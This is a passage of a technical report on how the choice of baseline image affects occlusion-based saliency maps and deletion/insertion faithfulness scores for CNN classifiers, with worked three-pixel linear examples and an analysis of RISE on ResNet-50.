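# How the choice of baseline image changes occlusion-based saliency maps and their evaluation

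## Occlusion maps, baseline images and the scores that use them

An occlusion-based saliency map shows which parts of an image matter to the output of an image classifier. To make one, a researcher covers part of the image, runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes, then repeats this for other parts until every pixel has a value. The pixels that replace the covered ones come from a baseline image, such as a flat colour, a blurred copy of the original image or random noise. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) found no systematic pattern in how researchers choose baseline images.

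The classifiers in these experiments are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over the image in layer after layer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a CNN that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, and returns a probability for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The probabilities add up to one. A saliency map, or attribution map, shows how important each pixel or region is to one of these outputs, usually the largest. Any procedure that produces such maps is an attribution method.

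The maps can help trace errors. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN common in this literature, and found "cow" among its predictions. Their map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, and they suspected that black sheep were scarce in the training data. A map can also show that a model got the right answer for a bad reason. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, mention tissue images in medical diagnosis, where a model may pick up on flaws in image quality that happen to accompany the disease.

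A saliency map can be correct and still look wrong to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but it will score poorly against a hand-drawn box around the car. The property that matters is faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. Human annotations cannot measure faithfulness, so researchers began covering pixels again, this time to test finished maps.

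### Why every pixel needs a value

The obvious way to test whether a region matters is to remove it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 explanation methods by how they simulate removal. Some fill the gap with a neutral value, some average the output over many possible values, and some train a separate model for each subset of the inputs. Training separate models makes sense for a table with a dozen columns, but a photograph would require a new network for every combination of regions.

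A standard CNN has no input value that means "no pixel here", and pixels cannot simply be left out. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network multiplies each 7 by 7 block of pixels by a filter and adds up the products, and its later layers require a list of exactly 9,216 numbers. Setting pixels to zero does not remove them, because zero represents a colour. In raw pixel values it is black, but many networks first subtract the average colour of the training images, and zero then represents that average. Brunke and colleagues point out that even an all-zero input can produce activity inside ResNet-50, because its layers add constants, called bias terms, whatever the input.

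Covering pixels therefore always means swapping them for others. The masking formula puts this in one line:

masked image = M·X + (1 − M)·A

Here X is the original image, A is the baseline image and M is the mask, an array with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where M is 1 the original pixel stays, where M is 0 the baseline pixel replaces it, and in between the two mix. For example, if a pixel has brightness 200 (on the usual scale from 0 to 255) and a mask value of 0.25, a black baseline gives 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 0 = 50, which is dark. With the same pixel and mask value, a white baseline gives 50 + 0.75 × 255, or about 241.

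Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) uses an earlier version of the formula, with a constant colour or noise in place of A. For blur, they instead let the mask control how strongly to blur each spot.

### Moving a patch across the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus used the simplest kind of mask, a grey square. They slid it across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a heat map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball was still in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the output depended most on the wheel.

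As a formula, the importance of patch i is

R(i) = f(X) − f(X with patch i taken from A)

where f is the classifier's output for the chosen class. A positive value means that covering the patch lowered the score. A negative one means that the score went up, so the patch had been counting against the class. The size of the square and the length of each step are free choices. Petsiuk and colleagues, who ran this method for comparison, used a 64 by 64 square and steps of 8 pixels. On a 224 by 224 image that comes to 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the classifier if the square never overhangs the edge.

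R(i) compares a picture that shows a dog's face with one that has a grey square in its place. The resulting number combines the effect of removing the face with any effect of adding the square. If the network treats the square as evidence for some class, as later cases show it may, the map includes that too. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues filled the square with random pixel values in 2014. This changes the effect of adding the square but doesn't remove it.

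### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), a method by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many random places in the image at once, then identifies which pixels tended to be visible when the score was high. With their settings, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in intermediate values between neighbouring cells. The mask now fades from 1 to 0 and has no hard edges.
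3. Cut a 224 by 224 window out of it, shifted by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the classifier and note the score for the chosen class.
5. Repeat with new masks, 8,000 of them for ResNet-50 or 4,000 for the older network VGG16, and average the masks, giving each one its score as a weight.

For a pixel λ and N masks, the result is

S(λ) = [f(X·M₁)·M₁(λ) + … + f(X·M_N)·M_N(λ)] / (N·E[M])

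where E[M] is the average value of the mask, here one half. S(λ) estimates the mean score over all masks that leave λ visible. A pixel that has no effect on the output does not get zero, then. It gets roughly the overall average score, and only the differences between pixels carry information.

The factor M(λ) inside the sum turns the scores into a map. Brunke and colleagues print the formula without it, which must be a mistake, because every pixel would then receive the same number, and the maps in their paper vary across the image.

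The grid is coarse because switching all 50,176 pixels independently would allow 2^50,176 masks, far too many to sample well. Petsiuk and colleagues also worried that tiny scattered changes could make the score jump for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. The coarse grid loses detail, and the method needs thousands of runs per image.

RISE uses an implicit baseline image. It multiplies the preprocessed image by the mask, so the network receives a zero wherever the mask is 0. Brunke and colleagues show that this is equivalent to setting the baseline A to the image that preprocessing turns into zeros, which is a flat average colour for the ResNet-50 in their tests. Using another baseline only requires replacing X·M in the RISE formula with M·X + (1 − M)·A. Each RISE mask replaces about half of the image with the baseline on average, far more than the roughly 8 per cent covered by a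 64 by 64 square in the sliding-patch method.

The comparisons below include four other attribution methods. Grad-CAM weights each of a convolutional layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps into one coarse map. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), adds up the gradients of the score along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's sum by the difference between the two images at that pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant until each pixel has its share. Shapley values come from the theory of how to divide costs fairly. They give each feature the average change in output when it switches from its baseline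 value to its real value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features.

### Deletion and insertion

Several methods produce different maps of the same photograph, and researchers want to know which map is most faithful. The usual test reuses the masking formula.

The deletion score measures how quickly the classifier's output falls as baseline pixels replace the image's pixels, starting with the most important according to the map. The classifier runs after each step, and the score is the area under the curve of its output against the fraction of the image replaced. Lower is better, because the output falls early when the pixels it depends on are replaced first. The insertion score is the area under the curve when the original pixels are restored to the baseline image in the same order. Here a larger area is better, because a good map makes the output rise early.

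Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, write both as sums over the d pixels of the image:

deletion = sum over i = 1, …, d of f(image with the i most important pixels replaced)

insertion = sum over i = 1, …, d of f(image with all but the i most important pixels replaced)

These areas differ only in scale, but f varies between papers. Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability of the class, while Picard and colleagues use the logit, the raw class score before the network converts its scores to probabilities.

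The procedure is older than the two names. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, called the first ordering "most relevant first", or MoRF. They replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, stopped after 100 blocks (15.7 per cent of the image), and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. Their score was the area over the curve, so higher was better. For a fixed starting score, a large area over the curve is equivalent to a small area under it. They also replaced the blocks in reverse order, "least relevant first" or LeRF, where the output should fall only near the end if the map is good.

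LeRF and insertion produce the same images in opposite order, but only if both runs use the same baseline and step size and go all the way between the photograph and the baseline. Suppose an image has four regions, a, b, c and d, from most to least important. After one step of insertion, a comes from the photograph and the rest from the baseline. Three steps of LeRF, which remove d, c and b, produce the same image. The insertion curve is therefore the LeRF curve read from right to left, and the areas under the two are equal. The 100-block runs of 2015 cover only the beginning of the curve, so their results can't be converted into full deletion scores.

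The rest of this report uses "deletion" for MoRF and "insertion" for LeRF. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) and some other papers use MIF and LIF for the same two curves, short for most and least influential (or important) first.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each score. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the photograph, which avoids sharp edges. They reasoned that on a plain canvas the outline of the restored region can itself resemble an object, so an oval patch may lead the classifier to answer "balloon". For deletion, they chose a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, and the score would then hardly fall. Both arguments are sensible, and both imply that the replacement affects the score independently of the map being tested. Petsiuk and colleagues also note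 that starting from blur raises the insertion scores of all methods.

With this arrangement, RISE had the best scores on ResNet-50. Its deletion score was 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for the sliding patch, and its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.677 and 0.662. Its lead over Grad-CAM on deletion is about 0.015. Scores from repeated runs of RISE varied by far less than that, but those runs changed only the random masks and kept the same baseline.

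### The usual baselines, and what makes one neutral

The table lists the most common replacements. The strength of a Gaussian blur, σ, is the width in pixels over which it smears the image.

| Baseline | What fills the gap | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 in every colour channel | Sundararajan and colleagues, for integrated gradients |
| Grey | 127 in every channel | Brunke and colleagues |
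| White | 255 in every channel | Brunke and colleagues |
| Zero after preprocessing | The colour that preprocessing turns into zero, often the dataset mean | Petsiuk and colleagues, for RISE |
| Dataset mean by position | The average colour of all images at that spot | Samek and colleagues, 2015 |
| Image mean | The average pixel value of the image itself | *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* |
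| Blur | A smeared copy of the same image | Samek and colleagues, 2015 (σ = 3); Brunke and colleagues (σ = 10) |
| Noise | Random colours for each pixel | Samek and colleagues, 2015 |

Samek and colleagues used two kinds of noise. In their main experiments, they drew colours from a uniform distribution, because they considered a region relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. But uniform noise has an average brightness of one half, and real photographs are often brighter than that near the top, where the sky is. They therefore also drew colours from a Dirichlet distribution fitted to the colour statistics of real images.

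The usual reason for preferring one of these baselines to another is that it is neutral. In the best-known version of this argument, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people blame an outcome on a cause by comparing it with what would have happened without the cause, so an attribution needs an input that represents absence. For object recognition, they proposed the black image, to which the networks give a score near zero. The near-zero score also makes the map simpler to interpret. Attributions from integrated gradients always add up to f(X) − f(A), so if f(A) is about zero, they add up to about f(X), and the map can be read as dividing the whole score among the pixels, without mentioning the baseline.

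A neutral baseline is an image to which the model gives almost no score for the class being explained. This condition is weak, because a network whose 1,000 probabilities add up to one can score an image near zero for "pomeranian" either by spreading its output thinly over every class or by putting nearly all of it on another class. Both images meet the condition, but only the first would be called uninformative. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that an adversarial example, a photograph altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier's output badly wrong, can also score near zero while still showing the object in full. They therefore wanted the baseline to convey an absence of signal too, which is harder to check than a score.

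Some popular choices fail even the weak condition. Brunke and colleagues note that a blur of σ = 3 or σ = 5, both used in earlier papers, can leave the probability of the original class well above zero, so they moved to σ = 10. But *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) observes that with a very large σ the blurred image resembles a constant colour, which makes it hardly a separate option from a constant-colour baseline.

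Black images and uniform noise meet the condition, since both score near zero, but they have other problems. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that both are outliers for a trained network. If they are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training images, the network's output on them may mean little. A constant colour also hides whatever shares that colour. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between image and baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel always gets zero, however much the classifier depends on it. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows this on ImageNet photographs. Sliding-patch occlusion has the same problem, since a black square over a black object changes nothing.

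Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee's *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user has to pick because nothing in the data fixes it. In occlusion work the user picks it twice, once when making the map and once when scoring it, and the two picks need not match. The experiments that follow test whether a different baseline changes which parts of a photograph appear important to the same network, and whether it changes which attribution method scores best. Neutrality is not enough to determine the choice of baseline, because baselines with a near-zero score can lead to different answers, even for a classifier with only three pixels.

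## A three-pixel linear classifier worked through

A linear classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(X) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. If a replacement value a covers pixel i, all the other terms stay as they were and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The occlusion formula then reduces to

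R(i) = f(X) − f(X with xᵢ = a) = wᵢ(xᵢ − a)

The weight comes from the classifier and the brightness from the photograph, but the user chooses the baseline a. When a rises by 0.1, the importance of pixel i falls by 0.1 × wᵢ. Importance therefore changes by different amounts for pixels with different weights, so their ranking can change.

### Three neutral baselines, three maps

The example photograph, X = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), has three pixels in a row, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The classifier has weights (1, −2, 1) and constant b = 0, so the score of X is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.1. The classifier detects a dark stripe, because the score rises when the outer pixels get brighter or the middle one gets darker.

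An image of one flat shade contains no stripe. Its score is a × (1 − 2 + 1), which is zero for every a, so black, mid-grey and white are all exactly neutral. They give these occlusion maps:

| Replacement | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| White (1) | −0.1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.1 |

With a black baseline, pixel 1 is the most important and pixel 2 counts against the class, but with grey or white, pixel 2 is the most important. The arithmetic is right in every row. The results differ because pixel 2 is a little brighter than black and much darker than white, so replacing it with black strengthens the stripe and replacing it with white removes it. The maps for the black and white baselines have a correlation of −0.94, so they are close to opposites.

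Pixel 2 overtakes pixel 1 at a = 0.43, or about 110 on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing the baseline from a grey of 100 to a grey of 127 is therefore enough to change which pixel matters most.

Checking the sum of each map does not help a user choose among them, because the total is 1.1 for any neutral baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on networks that model physical fields such as heat or fluid flow, recommends reporting the baseline with the map, because each baseline corresponds to a different question and the resulting maps need not be correlated.

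Flat shades are only some of the neutral images. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) defines a neutral baseline as one on the decision boundary, where the output equals the value that separates the two decisions, and notes that a single-layer network with more than one continuous input has infinitely many. If the boundary here is a score of zero, any image with x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0 qualifies. One of them is (0.8, 0.4, 0), which fades from light grey to black, and its map is (0.1, 0.4, 0.6). Pixel 3 now has the highest value, so a suitable neutral baseline can make any of the three pixels the most important. The paper also defines a fairness condition, meant to keep differences in how the inputs are distributed from biasing the result, and proves that a baseline with both properties exists for a single-layer network.

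### Other attribution methods give the same maps

The problem also affects other attribution methods. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that five methods give the same attributions on a linear model with a zero baseline. The five include one-pixel occlusion, integrated gradients, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel.

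Integrated gradients matches occlusion for any baseline value a, because the gradient of a linear score with respect to pixel i is wᵢ everywhere on the line from the baseline to the photograph. Multiplying the average gradient, wᵢ, by the difference between the images at that pixel gives wᵢ(xᵢ − a) again. Shapley values also agree, because switching a pixel changes the score by the same amount whatever order the pixels are switched in. If each RISE mask keeps or replaces every pixel independently with equal probability, RISE gives a constant plus half of R(i). In the example, its map is (1.0, 0.35, 0.85) with black and (0.5, 1.35, 0.35) with white, so the pixels rank as they do under occlusion.

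The bare gradient, here (1, −2, 1), needs no baseline, but it measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with two investments, whose total value in ten years is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar would grow more in the second. But if an investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the bare gradient a local attribution and the contributions global ones. A global attribution needs a starting point. For money, zero dollars is the obvious choice because it means no investment. The choice is less obvious for images, where zero brightness means black.

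Gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero, and preprocessing determines which colour zero represents. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel changes the photograph to (0.4, −0.3, 0.1), but the three-pixel classifier's score is still 1.1 because its weights add up to zero. Gradient × input now returns (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), which is the map for a grey baseline instead of a black one. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports that a constant shift of the input has the same effect on gradient × input maps for neural networks. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the reference point and the kind of shift.

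### Each map scores best under its own baseline

The deletion score strongly favors the black map when black replaces the removed pixels. Here the deletion score is the sum of the classifier's scores after each of the three removals, and lower is better. Removing pixels in the black map's order (1, 3, 2) changes the classifier's score from 1.1 to 0.2, then −0.4, then 0, so the deletion score is −0.2. Removing them in the white map's order (2, 1, 3) changes it from 1.1 to 1.5, then 0.6, then 0, so the deletion score is 2.1.

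With white as the replacement, the black map's scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 0, which total 2.8. The white map's scores are −0.5, −0.4 and 0, which total −0.9, so the white map wins with the lower total. The grey map ranks the pixels in the same order as the white map, so the two always tie.

| Replacement in the test | Black map (order 1, 3, 2) | Grey and white maps (order 2, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.2 | 2.1 |
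| Mid-grey | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| White | 2.8 | −0.9 |

This happens in every linear model. Each removal subtracts R(i) from the score, and the loss carries over to all later steps. The pixel that goes first lowers all d terms of the sum, the next one lowers d − 1 of them, and the last lowers only one. If u₁, u₂, …, u_d is the order of removal, then

deletion = d·f(X) − [d·R(u₁) + (d − 1)·R(u₂) + … + 1·R(u_d)]

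The best order makes the bracket as large as possible. By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products of two lists is largest when both lists are sorted in the same direction. The multipliers d, d − 1, …, 1 decrease, so the importances should decrease too. The best order therefore ranks pixels by decreasing R(i), calculated with the replacement that the test uses, and these R(i) values are the occlusion map for this baseline. For the black map in the example, the formula gives 3.3 − (2.7 + 1.2 − 0.4) = −0.2, as before.

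*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) derives this formula for all additive models, in which each input can have its own curve instead of a straight line. The replacement values can also differ from pixel to pixel, so the result covers blurred images and noise as well as flat colours.

Scoring probabilities instead of raw scores does not help either. Removing the pixels with the largest importances first gives the lowest possible score at every step, and therefore the lowest value of any function that increases with the score. If the three-pixel classifier converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, the totals under black replacement are 1.45 for the black map and 1.96 for the white map. Under white replacement, they are 2.10 for the black map and 1.28 for the white map. Hama and colleagues prove the general result for logistic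 regression and similar models.

The insertion score doesn't settle which map is better either. In a linear model, inserting a set of pixels adds to the output what deleting it subtracts, so the deletion and insertion scores add up to d × (f(X) + f(A)), which is 3.3 in the example. As with deletion, the black map wins under black replacement, with an insertion score of 3.5 against 1.2, and the white map wins under white replacement, with 4.2 against 0.5.

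A linear deletion test therefore measures how well a map agrees with the occlusion map for the test's own baseline. If one researcher makes maps with black and another with white, the test's baseline determines whose maps score better. A later benchmark measures how much of the advantage from a matching baseline remains in real networks. *OperatorSHAP* avoids the mismatch by giving each baseline its own explainer and its own reference, and finds that the choice of baseline then makes no meaningful difference to faithfulness. The linear case would predict this result, but it doesn't tell a user which baseline to pick.

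The black map's own total also moves from −0.2 to 2.8 when only the test's replacement changes. Hama and colleagues show a swing of this kind on a photograph of an albatross, which they gave to EfficientNet-B0, another CNN trained on ImageNet. They kept one saliency map and changed the replacement:

| Replacement | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.270 | 0.201 |
| White | 0.366 | 0.175 |
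| Mean | 0.663 | 0.187 |
| Blurred copy | 0.981 | 0.740 |

They take the 0.270 to mean that the network stops recognising the albatross once black covers about 27 per cent of the pixels. Replacing pixels with blur instead hardly affects its recognition of the bird. One photograph and one map can't show whether the ranking of methods would change, but the difference does mean that deletion scores from papers that use different replacements aren't comparable.

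### Pixels that match the baseline

If xᵢ = a, then R(i) = 0 for any weight. In the example, a flat baseline of 0.2 is as neutral as the others but matches the middle pixel, so its map is (0.7, 0, 0.4). The dark stripe that the classifier detects gets a score of 0, even though pixel 2 has the largest weight. Ancona and colleagues note that the baseline has to be a valid input, so a real pixel can have the same value that represents a missing one.

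Integrated gradients also gives no importance to features that equal their baseline values. Sturmfels and colleagues show this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* using Inception V4, a CNN that classifies ImageNet images. With a black baseline, the map for a correctly classified killer whale didn't highlight the black parts of the whale. In their medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a blood sugar level of zero. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives this fatal measurement no importance.

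With a baseline that differs from the background colour, background pixels can receive importance. Ancona and colleagues scaled images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which made their zero baseline a mid-grey. In an image of the digit 0, integrated gradients then gave high importance to the empty space in the middle. The absence of a stroke there is good evidence for a 0, but a baseline of −1 would have given the same pixels zero importance.

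Sturmfels and colleagues tried four replacements for the flat colour, and the three-pixel classifier shows what each of them does in the linear case.

- The maximum-distance baseline takes the farthest allowed value from each pixel, so no pixel can match it. For the photograph (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) it is (0, 1, 0). This image scores −2, so it isn't neutral, and its map (0.9, 1.6, 0.6) adds up to 3.1. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, like a photographic negative.
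- A blurred copy gives little importance to pixels that resemble their neighbours, because blurring barely changes them. The maps favour edges and fine texture.
- Uniform noise can match a pixel by chance. Averaging the maps from many noise images evens this out, but in a linear model the average is simply the map for the average baseline, which is mid-grey. Mid-grey pixels then get zero.
- Gaussian noise centred on the photograph itself averages out to the photograph. Apart from the effect of clipping values to the allowed range, the averaged linear map is zero everywhere.

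Sturmfels and colleagues also averaged over baselines drawn from the training images, a method called expected gradients. In a linear model, this is equivalent to using the dataset mean at each position as the baseline, so a pixel of average brightness for its position gets zero attribution. A real network's gradients change between the baseline and the photograph, so the equivalence doesn't generally hold. They found that the training-image maps looked reasonable, but warned against judging maps by eye.

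Sturmfels and colleagues then ran deletion-style tests on 1,000 correctly classified images, replacing the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy. Maps based on training images or uniform noise did better than most others. The blur-based map did equally well when the test also used blur, which fits the linear result. They wondered whether noise-based maps would gain in the same way from a test with noise, but left that experiment for later. When they instead covered a box around the centre of mass of each map, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. They attributed this to the object usually being in the middle of the photograph.

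The paper doesn't name a best baseline. All the maps used 500 samples, although flat baselines need fewer samples than random ones to converge. The amounts of blur and noise were somewhat arbitrary.

### Zero replacement and added noise

Picard and colleagues use linear models to argue more broadly that the choice of replacement in the deletion test also determines which attribution method scores best. They offer two propositions as proof.

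One claim is that when deleted pixels are replaced with zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the lowest possible deletion score. This is correct and generalizes the black row of the deletion table, provided the methods themselves also use zero as their baseline. Integrated gradients with a white baseline would produce the white map and score 2.1 instead of −0.2. The paper's formula for integrated gradients also has an extra factor of one half, which would halve the importances without changing their ranking.

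The other proposition concerns noise. The test adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, and Picard and colleagues conclude that the best method is Saliency, by which they mean the bare gradient w, along with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. This conclusion is wrong. The noise has a mean of one half, so each removal raises the score by wᵢ/2 on average, and the expected result is

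deletion = d·f(X) + ½[d·w(u₁) + (d − 1)·w(u₂) + … + 1·w(u_d)]

The bracket now has a plus sign, so the lowest score requires the smallest bracket. By the rearrangement inequality, the bracket is smallest when the smallest weights come first. Saliency's order, which puts the largest weights first, therefore produces the highest score.

This holds for the three-pixel classifier. Saliency removes the two pixels of weight 1 before the pixel of weight −2, which gives expected scores of 1.6, 2.1 and 1.1, a total of 4.8. Removing the pixel of weight −2 first gives 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, a total of 1.8. No order does worse than Saliency's.

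A lost minus sign probably explains the mistake. The proof for zero replacement omits the minus sign that removal produces from its printed sum, but its conclusion, largest first, is correct for the formula with the sign restored. The noise proof draws the same conclusion from a sum that should have a plus sign, so the conclusion is wrong there. Picard and colleagues extend both propositions to the insertion score, where the one for zero replacement again holds and the one for noise again fails.

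The claim still fails if we take the absolute value of the gradient, as Saliency usually does according to Ancona and colleagues. Doing so gives the best order here because the weight with the largest magnitude is negative, but it would give the worst order with the weights (−1, 2, −1). The claim would be true for noise with a negative mean, which darkens the pixels. With a mean of zero, every order has the same expected score, so the test can't distinguish between the methods.

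Adding noise also differs from the uniform baseline that Picard and colleagues describe for their experiments, which replaces the pixel's value with noise. In a linear model, this has the same average effect as replacing the pixel with mid-grey, so the best order is that of the grey map, and saliency isn't optimal there either.

The broader claim still holds after the correction. Even for a linear model, the choice of replacement determines which ranking scores best, because zero replacement favours the order of wᵢxᵢ and added noise favours the order of −wᵢ. Only the claim that the noise test favours Saliency is wrong.

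### Interactions and unfamiliar images

Covering one pixel never changes the importance of another in a linear model, but in a network it can. If a score is x₁ × x₂, pixel 1 has no effect once black covers pixel 2, while covering pixel 2 with white would leave pixel 1's effect intact. The baseline therefore affects both the pixel it covers and the importance of the pixels around it.

Methods that agree on a linear model can give different maps for a nonlinear one, even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two input values, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to the smaller value, and Shapley values assign one half to each. Occlusion assigns 1 to each, because setting either to zero removes the whole score, so its map adds up to 2.

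Matching the map's baseline to the test's also no longer guarantees the best score. Hama and colleagues give an example with three inputs that separately add 3, 2 and 1 to the score, with an interaction of −1.5 when the first two are both changed. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the insertion order 1, 2, 3. The order 1, 3, 2 has a larger area under the curve, 11.5 against 11, because it delays the negative interaction until the last step. Ancona and colleagues saw a related effect on the handwritten 0. One-pixel occlusion found the pixels that changed the score fastest at first, but integrated gradients did better after about 20 removals, probably because the pixels in the centre mattered as a group.

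A linear model also scores unfamiliar images the same way as familiar ones. Replacing pixel i with white produces a score drop of wᵢ(xᵢ − 1), whether or not the training images contained any white squares. For this reason, Sundararajan and colleagues consider altered inputs less of a concern for linear and logistic models. They warn that in a deep network, unfamiliarity alone may lower the score.

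## RISE and Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with supposedly neutral baselines

For the three-pixel classifier, black and white baselines are both exactly neutral but give nearly opposite maps. Brunke and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real network, the ResNet-50 from the Keras library, using photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They worked for Volkswagen and studied occlusion partly because a carmaker may have to check a supplier's network without access to its weights or gradients. They presented the results at a workshop of the 2020 European Conference on Computer Vision.

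They made their maps with RISE. Its masks are random, so two runs on the same photograph give different maps even if nothing else changes. This complicates any comparison of baselines, so they first measured how much the maps vary when the baseline stays the same.

### Three runs on the same photograph

Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each photograph, each time with a fresh set of up to 32,768 masks, about four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues had used. They otherwise used the standard settings of a 7 by 7 grid, a keep-probability of 0.5 (the chance that a grid cell stays visible) and the flat mean colour as the baseline. As the masks accumulated, they tracked the L2 distance between the maps from different runs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A photograph counted as converged if this distance fell below 2,000.

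For a picture of a bull mastiff, the three final maps were almost indistinguishable, but after 8,000 masks some pairs of maps were still more than 2,000 apart. The maps converged within 32,768 masks for only 389 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs.

The other 611 would have needed more masks, but this doesn't mean that RISE fails on them. Covert and colleagues describe RISE as a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses random masks to approximate each pixel's average score. This average is fixed once the user has chosen the photograph, network, baseline and type of mask. The outputs and mask values all lie between 0 and 1, so the law of large numbers guarantees that the estimate approaches this average as the number of masks grows. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so going from 8,000 to 32,768 roughly halves it. Brunke and colleagues stopped at 32,768 because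 of the computation required, since three runs already take 98,304 passes through the network for one photograph.

A newer experiment fits this rule well. *GeoXplain* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining the forecasts of large weather models, compared RISE maps made from independent sets of masks. Their average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of masks, the correlation should rise from 0.06 to about 0.67. The test covered only nine cases, but it used a very different kind of network.

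The figure of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues chose 2,000 because a histogram of the distances for 1,000 random photographs peaked there, and they checked by eye that maps with distances below it looked alike. But distances can't be negative, and their distribution usually has a long right tail, which puts the peak below the median. A threshold at the peak then fails more than half of the photographs, however good the maps are. Using four times as many masks would roughly halve every distance, but it would also roughly halve a threshold chosen this way, so about the same share of photographs would pass.

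The units are also unclear. The RISE formula gives average probabilities, which are at most about 1, so two maps of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most about 224 apart. Brunke and colleagues must have used a larger scale, but they don't state which. If it was 0 to 255, a distance of 2,000 means a typical difference of about 9 per pixel, which would be a fairly strict test.

Petsiuk and colleagues had reported that RISE's deletion score varied by only 0.0005 between three runs. The two results are compatible because that score is an average over the whole validation set, so errors in individual maps largely cancel out. Petsiuk and colleagues also acknowledged that some maps were noisy, especially when a picture contained objects of different sizes.

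### Why several goldfish make the map noisy

One of the photographs that failed shows several goldfish. The distances between its three maps stayed well below 2,000. Brunke and colleagues suggest that a mask that hides half of the picture almost always leaves at least one fish visible. The score for "goldfish" then stays high under nearly every mask, so RISE has little variation in the score from which to estimate each pixel's importance.

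A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a picture contains five fish, each in its own grid cell, and the network's score is 1 if at least one fish is visible and 0 otherwise. A pixel on a fish gets a map value of 1, because a fish is visible whenever that pixel is. A background pixel gets the probability that at least one fish is visible, which is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability that a cell is kept.

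| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Map value on a fish | 1 | 1 |
| Map value on the background | 0.969 | 0.410 |
| Difference | 0.031 | 0.590 |
| Typical error of a background pixel after 32,768 masks | 0.0055 | 0.011 |

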